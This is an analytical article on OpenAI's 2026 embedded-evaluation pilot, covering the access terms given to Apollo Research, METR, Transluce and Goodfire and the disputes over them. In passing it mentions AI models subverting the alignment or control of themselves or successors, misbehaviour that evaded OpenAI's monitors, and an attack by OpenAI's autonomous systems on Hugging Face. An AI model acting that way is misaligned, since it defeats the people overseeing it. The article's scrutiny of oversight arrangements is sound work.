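Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the training question and another on the other three.

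Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish something it learned in a conversation. If an employee mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found there. If the records didn't settle the matter, Apollo would need OpenAI to formally attest to the information before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the employee had said.

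The rule reasonably gives the company a chance to correct casual remarks that may be mistaken. But it also gives OpenAI the final say over facts that exist only in employees' memories, which may include the reasons for a decision.

METR has more freedom, because it sets its own priorities within the agreed access and can follow up what it finds. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again, having looked for their weaknesses in an earlier exercise.

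METR recently published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Some readers called for new regulation. A private memo might have been useful to Anthropic's engineers, but it could not have prompted this public response.

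### The promise of "employee-like" access

The programme gives assessors much less than OpenAI first promised. On September 12, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Anthropic had already pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily and chosen credible partners, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a separate commitment under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

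Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

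These limits matter because employees often know where the problems are. An assessor who can read every test result may still not know which result worried the people who ran the test. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee can't raise such a worry without OpenAI finding out.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and OpenAI denies that it was about safety concerns or speaking out. But employees who believe their account would be less willing to talk frankly to an outsider, and no access agreement can make up for that.

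OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

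OpenAI has given outsiders access that evaluators generally have not had before, but it has not kept the promise Altman made. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. How much this limit harms the results depends on what an assessor is studying. Transluce can learn a lot about a few selected tests without reading Slack, but Apollo needs to know about everything that shaped a model.

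### Apollo's complaint in December

By December 4, the scope of Apollo's access was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought it might now not be able to reach a definite conclusion.

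Narrow access can reveal a problem if the assessor happens to look in the right place, but it can do very little to show that there isn't one. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one of ten parts of a model's training rewarded subversion. Each part is equally likely to be the bad one, and at most one is bad. If the assessor examines one part perfectly and finds nothing, the chance of a problem elsewhere is still 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%. After eight clean parts, it is 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5%.

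If Apollo found no sign of subversion in that one part, OpenAI could truthfully say that an outside assessor had found none, and many readers would think this applied to the whole model. Apollo's right to explain what it could not examine is the main safeguard against this misreading.

No findings from any of the four embedded assessments appear to have come out by that date, and Transluce had barely begun.

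### Which terms protect an assessor's judgement

In October, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observed that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The agreements with Transluce and Apollo slightly reduce this control. OpenAI still decides what evidence they see and can ask them to remove some of it, but both assessors can tell the public when its decisions have limited their work.

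Transluce plans to go further by documenting the conditions it worked under according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of outside evaluations. Embedded assessment is new, as OpenAI says, but assessors already have at least one standard against which to report their terms. Transluce's promise to use AEF-1 doesn't mean that OpenAI's terms satisfy it.

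Such a standard is useful mainly because it makes omissions visible. Without one, each assessor can choose which terms to mention, and readers may not notice that one announcement covers payment and another doesn't. A standard can't make a lab grant more access, but a lab that repeatedly fell short of it would find it harder to call the resulting assessment independent.

Goodfire's position is harder to judge because few of its terms are public. For debugging, it may not need the protections that Transluce negotiated. OpenAI wants to know why a training run is going wrong, so it has good reason to give Goodfire the access it needs and listen to what it finds. Goodfire would need protection if it found a problem that OpenAI didn't want to fix, or something the public ought to know about a model already in use. No public term gives Goodfire editorial control or guarantees that it can publish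 such a finding.

It also has larger conflicts of interest than Transluce. OpenAI had explored buying the company a few months earlier, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in it. OpenAI's protocol calls for conflict disclosures, but these help the public only if they are published.

Goodfire could answer most of these doubts by reporting its own terms under AEF-1 alongside Transluce. The most useful facts would be whether OpenAI pays Goodfire, who decides which findings Goodfire publishes, and whether Goodfire can tell the board's committee about a fault that OpenAI's researchers have not addressed. Goodfire could report all of this without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

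Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January 2027. Its list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused should then allow a first comparison between the written terms and how OpenAI applied them.
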